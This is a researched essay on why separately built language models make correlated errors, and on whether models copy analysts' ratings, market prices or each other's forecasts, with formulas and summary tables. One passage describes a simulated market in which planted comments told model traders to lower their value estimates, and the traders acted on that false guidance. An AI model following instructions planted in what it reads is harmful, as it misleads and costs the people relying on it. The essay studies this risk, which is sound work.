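One study compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The study also used a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options. There, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Nearly every pair of models agreed more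 than chance would predict.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs agreed most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On Helm, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Switching to another company's model therefore does not remove the similarity, which is greatest among the models that people most want to use.

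The questions themselves may explain the result for accurate models. When two models are more accurate, a larger share of the questions they both miss have a very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. If both models give the correct answer to a question whose key is wrong, they are counted as making the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. The human rating is used here as the outcome was in Spiro's study, so if a person rates an applicant too harshly, all the models appear too generous at once.

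Newer models show more of this kind of agreement on at least one test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, but giving weaker models the same vote as the best one could also contribute to it.

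These tests are very different from forecasting. The right answers are already known, so a model's errors need not come from bad luck. The measure also does not work for yes-or-no events, because they have only one wrong answer and two forecasters who are both wrong always agree.

### How much agreement to expect

Whether 60% agreement is high depends on how often independent models would agree. Assuming that they choose at random among the wrong options understates that rate, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one of the three wrong options attracts 75% of the models that miss a question, and the others attract 15% and 10%. Two of these models choosing independently will then agree 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² of the time, which is about 60%.

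In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a general case against using a single baseline. They argue that a claim of monoculture means "more agreement than expected", and that the researcher decides what to expect by choosing the baseline, models and questions. Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper.

Their first experiment adds the difficulty of each question to the baseline. Suppose, for example, that two models each get 70% of questions right. Half the questions are easy, and each model has a 95% chance of answering one correctly. The other half are hard, and the chance is 45%. The models answer independently. Someone who knows only their overall accuracy would expect both to be right or both wrong on 58% of the questions. The actual figure is 70.5%, because both models tend to succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones.

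Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. They then subtracted each model's predicted chance of success on a question from its actual result, and correlated the remainders between models. On the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had studied, allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement, and for some pairs of models the excess became slightly negative.

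The second experiment shows that this correction can make a group of models that are all alike look independent. Jo and colleagues first applied it to OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess agreement, although these models presumably share much of their design and training. With no other models for comparison, the method classed any question they all missed as hard. Excess agreement among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right.

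If ten models all mistakenly counted the retailer's warehouse sale as ordinary profit, the method would likewise rate the report as a hard question and the models as independent. But the report might be hard only for those models, since a junior accountant might find the mistake at once.

Adding more hidden factors to the baseline always explains more of the agreement between models. Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of right and wrong answers is consistent with independent models if the baseline is flexible enough. They therefore advise researchers to choose baselines based on theory, include varied models and questions, and report whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines.

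Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions for the two leaderboards. On Helm, a single scale of ability describes the models well, which could mean that they are independent or that they are too similar for the test to show otherwise. On Hugging Face, the models fall into two clusters that match who built them more closely than any difference in subject knowledge, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some monoculture.

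The choice of measure also explains some odd results. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) records only whether each forecast was right or wrong, and finds a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which is lower than the 0.77 Spiro found between models from three different companies. Models from different companies are surely not more alike than copies of one model, so the two correlations cannot be on the same scale.

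Averaging ten models does not remove an error they share, whether the error comes from the question or from the models. The baseline matters when an analyst asks whether other forecasters would have done better. Jo and colleagues note that a human baseline requires choosing which people to use. In earnings forecasting, the natural choice is the analysts the models are supposed to support, forecasting the same companies on the same dates without a model's help.

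## Why separately built models make similar mistakes

Ten models from ten companies might all count the retailer's warehouse sale as ordinary profit for any of several reasons. They may have learned accounting from the same websites, or their developers may have trained them all to write the smooth summaries that people like. Some may have learned from answers that another of the ten wrote. They may be so accurate that they now get only the hardest cases wrong, and this is one. Or they may all have retrieved the same mistaken news article. The cause determines which remedy will help an analyst. If the error came from the article, switching news services could help more than adding another company's model. But a new news service won't correct a misconception that a model learned in training.

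### Similar answers and similar mistakes

Much of the research on why models resemble one another uses requests that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 such requests. It compared them using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. Answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause because developers keep their training methods secret, but they suggested shared data pipelines or training on text written by other models.

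Some of this similarity comes from answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, the earlier paper's threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the resemblance. Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

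The trend over time also depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu et al., 2026) compared models that five developers released between 2024 and 2026. The developers' models moved 10% closer together when measured by embeddings, but 9.6% further apart when their answers were matched sentence by sentence. On 90 pairs of answers, the sentence-by-sentence measure agreed better with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing.

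Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that give similar answers also make similar mistakes. They compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended requests in pairs, since two texts with a similar structure take up less space compressed together than separately, and corrected for the texts' length and choice of characters. Models whose answers had more structure in common chose the same wrong answer more often on all ten sets of exam questions, although the link was modest. Similarity in the answers' meaning predicted no additional shared mistakes.

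That result makes me cautious about using converging metaphors to explain converging forecasts. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found a similar split between wording and substance in 61,565 programs that people had submitted to contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning site. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in their wording, but Burtch found no such convergence in how they approached the problem.

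### The same training text

Large collections of text often contain many factual errors, which a model may learn in pretraining, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If two companies collect much the same web pages, their models can learn the same errors without either company copying the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that forecasters could acquire shared assumptions this way, for example about how often a certain kind of event happens.

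Most evidence that shared training text explains these similar mistakes is indirect. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four families of models about the features of 300 writing systems. All four departed from the expected answers in nearly the same directions and by nearly the same amounts. The paper attributes this to the web text they were all trained on. But the models also had similar post-training, and some may have been trained on other models' outputs, so their agreement alone doesn't show that the web text was the cause.

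In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had received no post-training. They used 950 general examples and 30 that showed how to set out a metaphor but did not mention any of the five topics they were going to test. The model still had a favourite metaphor for four of the five topics. These preferences must have come from pretraining.

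The researchers then added one example about each topic. When the example used the metaphor the model already used most often, that metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model didn't use that comparison and still wrote that time is a river in 48% of its answers. The model began to use an implausible metaphor only after it was given five to seven copies.

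Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training reveals and strengthens tendencies from pretraining but does not easily add new ones. If the same is true of forecasts, developers who pretrain on similar text will find it hard to make their models' forecasts differ. But the experiment used only one pretrained model, so it cannot show that models from different companies start with the same favourites. Schaeffer and colleagues did test 15 models from three companies, and those models mostly chose the river.

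A direct test would be to train several models by the same method, some on the same text and some on non-overlapping text, and compare their errors on later events. This is expensive for large models but practical for small ones. For now, evidence from existing forecasters supports little more than a guess. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that Grok 4's forecasts differ from those of other leading models because its pretraining was different, but they did not have access to its training data.

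### Training towards answers that people prefer

Post-training usually starts with example answers and moves on to pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. If the raters for separately built models have similar preferences, the models will learn similar habits. For instance, a habit of giving moderate probabilities would make several forecasters too cautious about the same near-certain events.

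Qiu and colleagues followed two series of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. After training on example answers, the average embedding distance between the models was 0.252. Training on preferred answers reduced it to 0.172, and a final stage that rewarded correct answers reduced it to 0.164. The models also moved closer on the sentence-by-sentence measure. This is the best evidence that preference training itself makes models more similar. But the Allen Institute for AI built both series, so the models may have converged because one developer trained them on similar preferences.

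Training on example answers can also narrow what a model produces. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much a single OLMo 3 model's answers to the same request varied. A version trained on worked solutions written by two other models lost 62% of the variety it had before post-training. A version trained on a wider mix of sources had lost 38% at the same stage. Models that skipped the examples and received only rewards for correct answers lost 7%.

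A model's answers can become less varied without becoming more like other models' answers. Ten models could each repeat their own answer every time and still disagree with one another, and averaging them would then work well. Qiu and colleagues found something close to this in newer models, which repeated themselves more on most measures and also grew less like other developers' models on most measures. A study showing that one model's answers have become less varied therefore cannot establish that separately built forecasters are converging.

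Post-training may also remove shared mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that it reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models learn from the web. To measure its overall effect on forecasts, researchers could give the same questions to two developers' models before and after each stage of post-training. If shared error increased during preference training, that would suggest preference training caused the increase. Any shared error present before that stage would have an earlier cause. This test is feasible with OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 because their developer publishes the intermediate versions.

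### Learning from other models

Developers often train one model to imitate another's answers, a practice called distillation. This usually costs a small fraction of what it cost to build the original model. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the version of OLMo 3 that reasons step by step learned from about 2.3 million solutions by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another version learned partly from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. An analyst who consulted OLMo for an opinion independent of these companies would therefore be using a model trained on their models' answers.

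Whether a student model copies its teacher's mistakes depends on how it is trained. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this by giving a teacher a recognisable fault. The teacher broke off lists after the seventh item in 2.25% of its answers. The students were trained under one of two common rules. Forward KL penalises a student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write, and students trained this way showed the fault in about 1.5% of answers. Reverse KL mainly penalises a student for writing things the teacher would not, so the student can ignore the teacher's rarer habits. None of 6,400 answers from students trained this way had the fault.

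The closest test of whether students also inherit errors of judgement comes from particle physics. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied programs that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. It trained each small student program twice, with and without a teacher. In all 30 teacher-student pairings, the student trained with the teacher repeated more of that teacher's mistakes than the one trained without. When two teachers disagreed about a jet that should have been rejected, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did.

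The student models still became more accurate, because learning from a teacher removed many more mistakes than it added. An analyst choosing a single model should therefore prefer the distilled one, but an analyst who already consults the teacher would learn less from the student than its accuracy suggests.

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for forecasts. Researchers would train two versions of a student model, one with a teacher and one without, then have the teacher and both students forecast events that happened after all their training data. If the distilled student's errors had a larger covariance with the teacher's than the other student's did, distillation would be responsible for the difference.

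Models can also learn from one another by accident as model-written text spreads across the web. The best-known concern is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that rare kinds of text gradually disappear when each new model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose 1% of analysts' reports mention that a retailer's main supplier could go bankrupt. If a model trains on 100 reports, there is a 37% chance that none of them mention this risk. A second model trained only on the first one's reports cannot recover what the first one missed.

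The outcome is different if developers add the models' reports to the original ones, because the supplier's bankruptcy stays in the training data. Later researchers have made this their main reply to the 2024 result. It describes ordinary practice better, since developers rarely throw away the human text they have.

Research on model collapse gives forecasters a reason to check whether newer models put too little probability on unusual outcomes. It does not show that they do, because it concerns the variety of generated text, not the accuracy of probabilities. It also follows successive generations of one model. Two companies' models could each lose variety but settle on different answers, which would make their errors less alike. Collapse would produce a monoculture only if the models were trained on each other's text or already tended towards the same answers.

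### Better models and the errors that remain

Several studies, including one by Kim and colleagues on multiple-choice tests, find that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. After allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, they found more overlap in mistakes in the stronger groups. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. But Jo and colleagues, who allowed for each question's difficulty separately, found that difficulty accounted for much of the excess agreement.

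Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers to keep distillation from confounding the result. This precaution is incomplete because a model can learn from the answers of another company's model, as OLMo 3 did.

Greater capability could also raise the correlation between models' errors without creating any new shared mistake. Suppose two models' errors have a shared part with a variance of 4 and private parts with a variance of 12 each, so that they correlate at 4/16, or 0.25. If better training reduces the private variance to 2 and leaves the shared part unchanged, both models become much more accurate, but the correlation rises to 4/6, or 0.67. The average of a great many such models has an error variance of about 4 both before and after the training. Averaging therefore used to reduce a single model's error variance by 12, and now reduces it by only 2.

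In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied capability in a financial setting by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its underlying value. Each model decided how much to buy or sell five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged the five decisions. They then fitted a line for each model to show how strongly it traded on the gap between price and value. The "non-corrective" part of a model's trading is the part that this line did not explain.

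Ross and colleagues correlated these unexplained parts for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher average capability had higher correlations, both when capability was measured by user ratings on a chatbot comparison site and when it was measured by a general knowledge exam. Capability and shared provider together accounted for 47.5% of the differences in correlation between pairs using the ratings, and 58% using the exam. Pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs. Averaging many of the models would reduce the variance of their unexplained trading only from 0.021 to 0.010. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, an unlimited number of such models would be worth about two independent ones.

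The paper has too few pairs of models from the same company to rule out a sizeable effect of sharing a provider. Its appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the main text and the 21 pairs imply seven. Any seven of those eight would include only three same-company pairs. The evidence on capability is also less certain than the reported significance suggests, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

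A larger problem is that the unexplained part of a trade may not be a mistake. Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, but their scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' views. Two good models might both buy a little more when analysts are optimistic. This could be sensible, but the method would count it as correlated non-corrective behaviour. Weaker models probably respond to such cues less consistently, which would lower their correlations. The experiment shows that stronger models behave more alike, but not that they share more error. Ross and colleagues also report the variance that averaging cannot remove only for all seven models together, so their results don't show whether it rises with capability.

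Other evidence suggests that a model's family has some influence on its mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to infer from 15 open models' internal activity whether each model treated a claim as true. The classifiers' errors correlated at 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

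Changing families helped so little because it only slightly reduced the errors that two models share. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they will both accept 9.8% of them at an error correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Cutting each model's error rate to about 17%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would help as much as changing families. For an analyst, a more accurate second model may help more than a less similar one, although these figures concern fixed claims and may not carry over to forecasts.

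To separate the effect of capability from that of training text, researchers could use families of models that differ in size but learned from the same text. They would measure the covariance of forecast errors on the same events between two developers' small models, then between their large ones. Rising correlation would be a side effect of improvement if the large models had lower covariance than the small ones, but a reason for concern if they had higher covariance.

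### Reading the same news

Models can also make the same mistake because someone gave them the same false information. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with one asset. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after another third. Language-model traders saw the price, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy signal of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random, and the price rose or fell with the balance of orders.

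Each market contained only one type of language model. As these models replaced random traders, the average distance between price and true value shrank steadily for all three models tested. When language models did all the trading, this distance ranged from 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively on the gap, to 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded most cautiously. Similar behaviour helped here because the models were all responding to a roughly correct signal.

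In the next experiment, every trader also read eight comments in each round. With mixed, generic comments, prices still tracked value better than in a market of random traders. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower estimate. When the true value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, a trader who believed the comments would lower the estimate from 120 to between 84 and 90 and sell. At full participation, the distance between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. All three models had always traded in the right direction with the mixed comments, but in this version Sonnet did so only 42% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54% and the Gemini model 68%.

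The simulation clearly shows that shared false information can overwhelm a market of otherwise helpful traders, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen. Real commentary is seldom unanimous, and the false comments included an instruction to act on them. The market also had no informed traders who could profit by betting against the models. Each market used a single type of model, so the simulation does not test whether different companies' models would fail together. However, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that models from five providers were all highly susceptible to fabricated news.

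Genuine news can also shift different models' forecasts in the same direction. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave two small open models 500 resolved questions, with and without retrieved articles. Only 15% of the events happened. The models' average forecasts were 33% and 42% without articles, and 49% and 48% with them. The articles made both models slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but their Brier scores worsened from 0.159 to 0.250 and from 0.192 to 0.226. Forecasting 15% every time would have scored 0.127. The forecasts probably rose because newspapers write about a possible merger or resignation far more often than about one that nobody expects, so each article makes the event seem more likely.

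These were small models (7 and 8 billion parameters), and stronger ones may discount such coverage better. At the 2026 World Cup, seven leading models' forecasts were about as far apart with web search as without it. That comparison does not settle the question, because a shared article can move every forecast by the same amount without bringing them closer together.

Studies of model forecasts often don't separate this cause from the others. Aitchison and colleagues did the research in advance and put the results into fixed prompts, so the models they compared appear to have read the same evidence. This makes it hard to tell how much of the models' similarity came from training. Grok 4 differed more from the others, and this is easier to interpret because different articles cannot explain it.

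Ross and colleagues offer a formula for dividing up shared behaviour. They write each model's unexplained behaviour as the sum of a part common to its family, a part common to everyone in the same environment, and a part of its own. If the three parts are independent and have variances a, e and n, the correlations are:

same family: (a + e) / (a + e + n)

different families: e / (a + e + n)

The formula assumes that nothing in training connects one model family to another, so it attributes any correlation between different companies' models to what they read when forecasting or to the situation they are in. If the companies trained on the same web pages or on each other's models' answers, e will also include those effects, and a researcher could blame the news for a mistake the models learned in training.

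An experiment could avoid this assumption by varying the articles the models read. Researchers would give two companies' models either the same articles or separate sets of articles on each question, then compare the covariance of their errors under the two conditions. Any extra covariance with the same articles would measure the effect of shared reading. A third condition with no articles would show how much their errors covary before they read anything. No published study of forecasts appears to have made this comparison, although it requires only existing models and a set of questions whose outcomes the models have not seen.

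## Whether language models follow opinions they are shown

A language model can follow an opinion when it could form its own view and is then shown someone else's, such as a broker's rating, a market price or another model's forecast. Two models can also make the same mistake without either following the other, for example because both read the same false article. Researchers can isolate the effect of an opinion by asking a model the same question with and without it. Any mistake the model would have made anyway appears in both answers, so apart from chance variation, the difference between them comes from the opinion.

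Other people's opinions can be good evidence, so judging whether a model moved too far toward them requires a standard for how far it should have moved.

### How far a forecaster should move

Suppose a model forecasts a retailer's earnings and then sees the analysts' consensus. If neither forecast is biased, the model does best to answer with a weighted average of the two. Let s₁ be the model's typical miss, s₂ the typical miss of the consensus, and r the correlation between their errors. The weight on the consensus that minimises the expected squared error is:

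weight on the consensus = (s₁² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

If the model typically misses by 12 cents, the consensus misses by 6 and their errors are independent, the consensus should get 80% of the weight. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the consensus should get all the weight, because the model's own forecast adds nothing. If the model misses by 8 cents, the consensus misses by 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the consensus should get 36%.

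A model that abandons its own forecast for the consensus may be behaving sensibly, because ignoring the consensus may waste information. But an opinion that carries no information about the outcome deserves no weight.

### Analysts' ratings in the prompt

*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested models on 8,868 analyst reports about individual companies. Each report was about 4,000 tokens long and opened with the analyst's rating of the shares as bullish, neutral or bearish. The prompt told the model that it was an investor and asked for its own rating. The model saw each report in one of three versions: the original, a copy without the first sentence, and a copy with a different, invented rating.

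Hu and Zhao call the share of answers that match the rating a "herding score". The name is misleading, because a model can agree with an analyst after reading the analyst's arguments, and scores were high even without the first sentence, which gave the rating. Since 72% of the real ratings were bullish, a model that always answered "bullish" would have scored 72% without reading anything. The evidence that models follow the rating is how much the score rose when the rating was included.

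Hu and Zhao describe the rise as 5 to 10 percentage points, but their figures for the 19 models they list range from 6 to 21. The table shows five of those models. I calculated the last column from the other columns.

| Model | Agreed with analyst, rating removed | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Matched an invented rating | Answers the invented rating changed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
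| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 95% | 34% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 96% | 49% | 38% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80% | 91% | 36% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 96% | 60% | 39% |
| Gemma 7B | 88% | 98% | 11% | 0% |

The last column allows for matches that would have happened anyway. GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst on about 13% of reports when it saw no rating, so its own judgement could have matched a false rating at most that often. It matched on 34%, so the false rating must have changed its answer on at least 21% of reports. GPT-4.1 was about as easy to sway as the small Mistral model. Gemma 7B agreed more often with real ratings but showed no sign of following invented ones, perhaps because the rest of the report contradicted them.

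It is harder to establish whether following made the models less accurate. Hu and Zhao graded each rating against the shares' later returns, classing 30% of returns as bullish, 30% as bearish and 40% as neutral. The analysts were right 33.1% of the time, and random ratings in the same proportions as theirs would have been right 32.8% of the time. By this measure the analysts' ratings contained almost no information. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40%.

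When shown the ratings, the models also scored about 33%. Without them, the four commercial models improved by less than one point, and several small open models fell to about 27%. The worst constant answer would score 30%, so something other than judgement, such as answers that the grading program could not read, may have caused those low scores. Models that follow worthless ratings reproduce the analysts' lack of skill, but this test cannot show that they would have done better without the ratings.

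Hu and Zhao then removed every sentence containing a word that a standard list marks as strongly subjective. Accuracy rose by about two points for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet and by half a point for GPT-5.1. The small open models that had fallen to about 27% gained 5 to 7 points, returning to roughly the analysts' level. Most of the other open models gained less than 4 points, and no model reached 40% accuracy. Hu and Zhao conclude that the models reasoned more independently, but the models may simply have answered "neutral" more often when the reports contained no opinions, and "neutral" was the answer most likely to be right.

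They also fine-tuned three open models to prefer answers written without the analyst's opinion, and they report that this reduced herding and improved accuracy. But the model that wrote the preferred answers had been given the shares' actual performance, so the training rewarded the use of hindsight as well as independence from the analyst.

### Other traders' decisions

People in markets see others' actions more often than stated conclusions such as a broker's rating, and they have to work out the reasons for those actions. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) of the Federal Reserve repeated a 2009 experiment of this kind, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset. They replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

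The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the earlier trades and the current price. Before learning the colour of their signal, they state whether they would buy, sell or stay out for each colour. A trader is herding if they would buy on either colour after others have mostly bought.

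Whether herding is profitable depends on how much of the information in earlier trades the price already reflects. In the first version, the price fully reflects each trade. One purchase raises it from 50 to 70. A trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at 50 and sell, while one with a good signal should value it at 84 and buy. Traders should therefore always follow their own signals, and herding is never profitable.

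In the second version, the computer sets the price as if most trades came from uninformed traders, so the price moves too little. After two purchases it has reached only 58. A trader who knows that the buyers were probably informed should value the asset at 69 even with bad news, and so should buy whichever colour they see. In the third version, the price stays at 50, and herding becomes profitable once the numbers of purchases and sales differ by two.

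| How the price responds to trades | Decisions where herding would have paid the models | Professionals who used their own signal | Models that used their own signal | Models that herded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 0% | 46% | 61% | 0% |
| Too little | 37% | 51% | 97% | 0% |
| Not at all | 38% | not tested | over 99% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders could make markets less prone to bubbles. They call acting on one's own signal "rational", but in the second and third versions it often cost the models money. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals also herded little, in about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second. When the professionals departed from their signals, they mostly did so in other ways, such as staying out of the market or trading against the majority.

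The models' explanations show why they never herded. Most of them valued the asset at 70 on good news and 30 on bad news and compared that value with the price, which left out the earlier trades. In one round of the second version, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received bad news, valued the asset at 30 and sold, but the correct value was 83. In the first version, the same shortcut led some models to sell on good news once the price had passed 70.

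The models therefore acted independently because they failed to use evidence. A more capable model that worked out what the earlier trades implied would correctly herd in the second version. This makes me doubt that the result will hold for models newer than the four Hansen and Lee tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

Hansen and Lee did get the models to herd, which they describe as guiding them to maximise profit, but their prompt gave the models the answer. Whenever herding paid, it told the model that it was optimal to "follow the herd". In the second version, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, although herding paid in 82%, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. Nova Pro never herded in that version. General encouragement had almost no effect. The models went on using their own signals when Hansen and Lee told them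 that they were professional traders trained to maximise profits, and when another test made each unit of winnings worth a million pounds.

Changing the colours had a larger effect. When red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Llama 3 sometimes bought on either colour, partly because it still treated green as good news. If it bought on green after others had mostly bought, the trade counted as herding, although the model may have been misreading its own signal.

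Profitable herding also has a downside for the market. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 rounds of trading in which everyone herded whenever it was profitable. The median gap between price and true value closed faster than when everyone used their own signals, but the average gap never closed, because in a few runs the early signals were wrong and a cascade kept the price near the wrong value.

### Crowd forecasts and market prices

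In forecasting, the opinion a model sees is usually another probability for the same event. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, now mainly of historical interest. In its second study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 unresolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. After each forecast, the researchers told the model the median human forecast and asked it to revise its own if appropriate. They also told it that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong.

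Both models improved when they revised their forecasts, with GPT-4's Brier score falling from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. But averaging each model's original forecast with the human median gave 0.12, significantly better than either model's revision. The models moved further when they had started further from the crowd, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the initial gap and the size of the move. These correlations do not measure how much of the gap the models closed, so the models may have moved too little, too much or inconsistently.

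Anyone who has both the model's forecast and the human forecast can average them, so a model's revision is useful only if it is more accurate than that average. The result comes from 31 questions and two old models, so it is weak evidence about current systems, but the average is still the right benchmark. A later study, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), added the human forecast to prompts that asked models to revise their forecasts in response to news. This did not measurably improve the revisions.

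Market prices are usually better evidence than a single model's opinion, so a model should give them a lot of weight. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' probabilities with the market data in their prompts. Most models stayed close to the market but gave less extreme probabilities, and Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100% even when the market did. The comparison covers only outcomes that happened, for which a cautious forecast always scores worse than a bold one, so it doesn't show whether the caution was a mistake. Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench also covered events that did not happen. Most entries did worse than the price they were given, which suggests that departing from the price is often a mistake.

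A model can match the human crowd by copying its forecast, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends measuring how much a system improves on the crowd. An analyst who already knows the consensus also needs to know how much the system improves on it.

### Models that read one another's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether models benefit from seeing one another's forecasts. They gave 202 Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 to groups of three models. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of them. Each model made a forecast alone, then read all three forecasts with their reasoning and revised its own. They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, where lower is better and confident mistakes are penalised more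 heavily than under the Brier score.

| Group | Information | Median before reading | Median after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all three | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all three | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the improvement in the first row, about 4%, was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a simple correction would raise the p-value to about 0.07. The benefit of mixing models is therefore plausible but uncertain. The copies did slightly worse after reading one another, but the difference was not significant.

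If the pattern is real, it fits the formula for how far to move. A model can learn little from a copy's forecast, which has nearly the same errors as its own, and will become too confident if it treats that forecast as independent support. Models from different companies make somewhat different errors, so they can learn more from one another. The group's median improved, whereas on Estimize the consensus got worse when people could see one another's forecasts. The difference may arise because the models read the arguments as well as the numbers, or because three forecasters reading one another once are less likely to entrench an early error than a crowd watching a running consensus.

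### Asking a model to disagree

An analyst who worries that a model is repeating the consensus might ask it for a contrarian forecast. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested a similar request in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third had to give a different one. People could earn a $1 bonus for succeeding. The researchers promised the models in the second and third groups a reward but did not pay them.

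The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer:

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models changed their answers to suit the instruction. They were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. The results varied by model. When told to differ, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, and two copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time.

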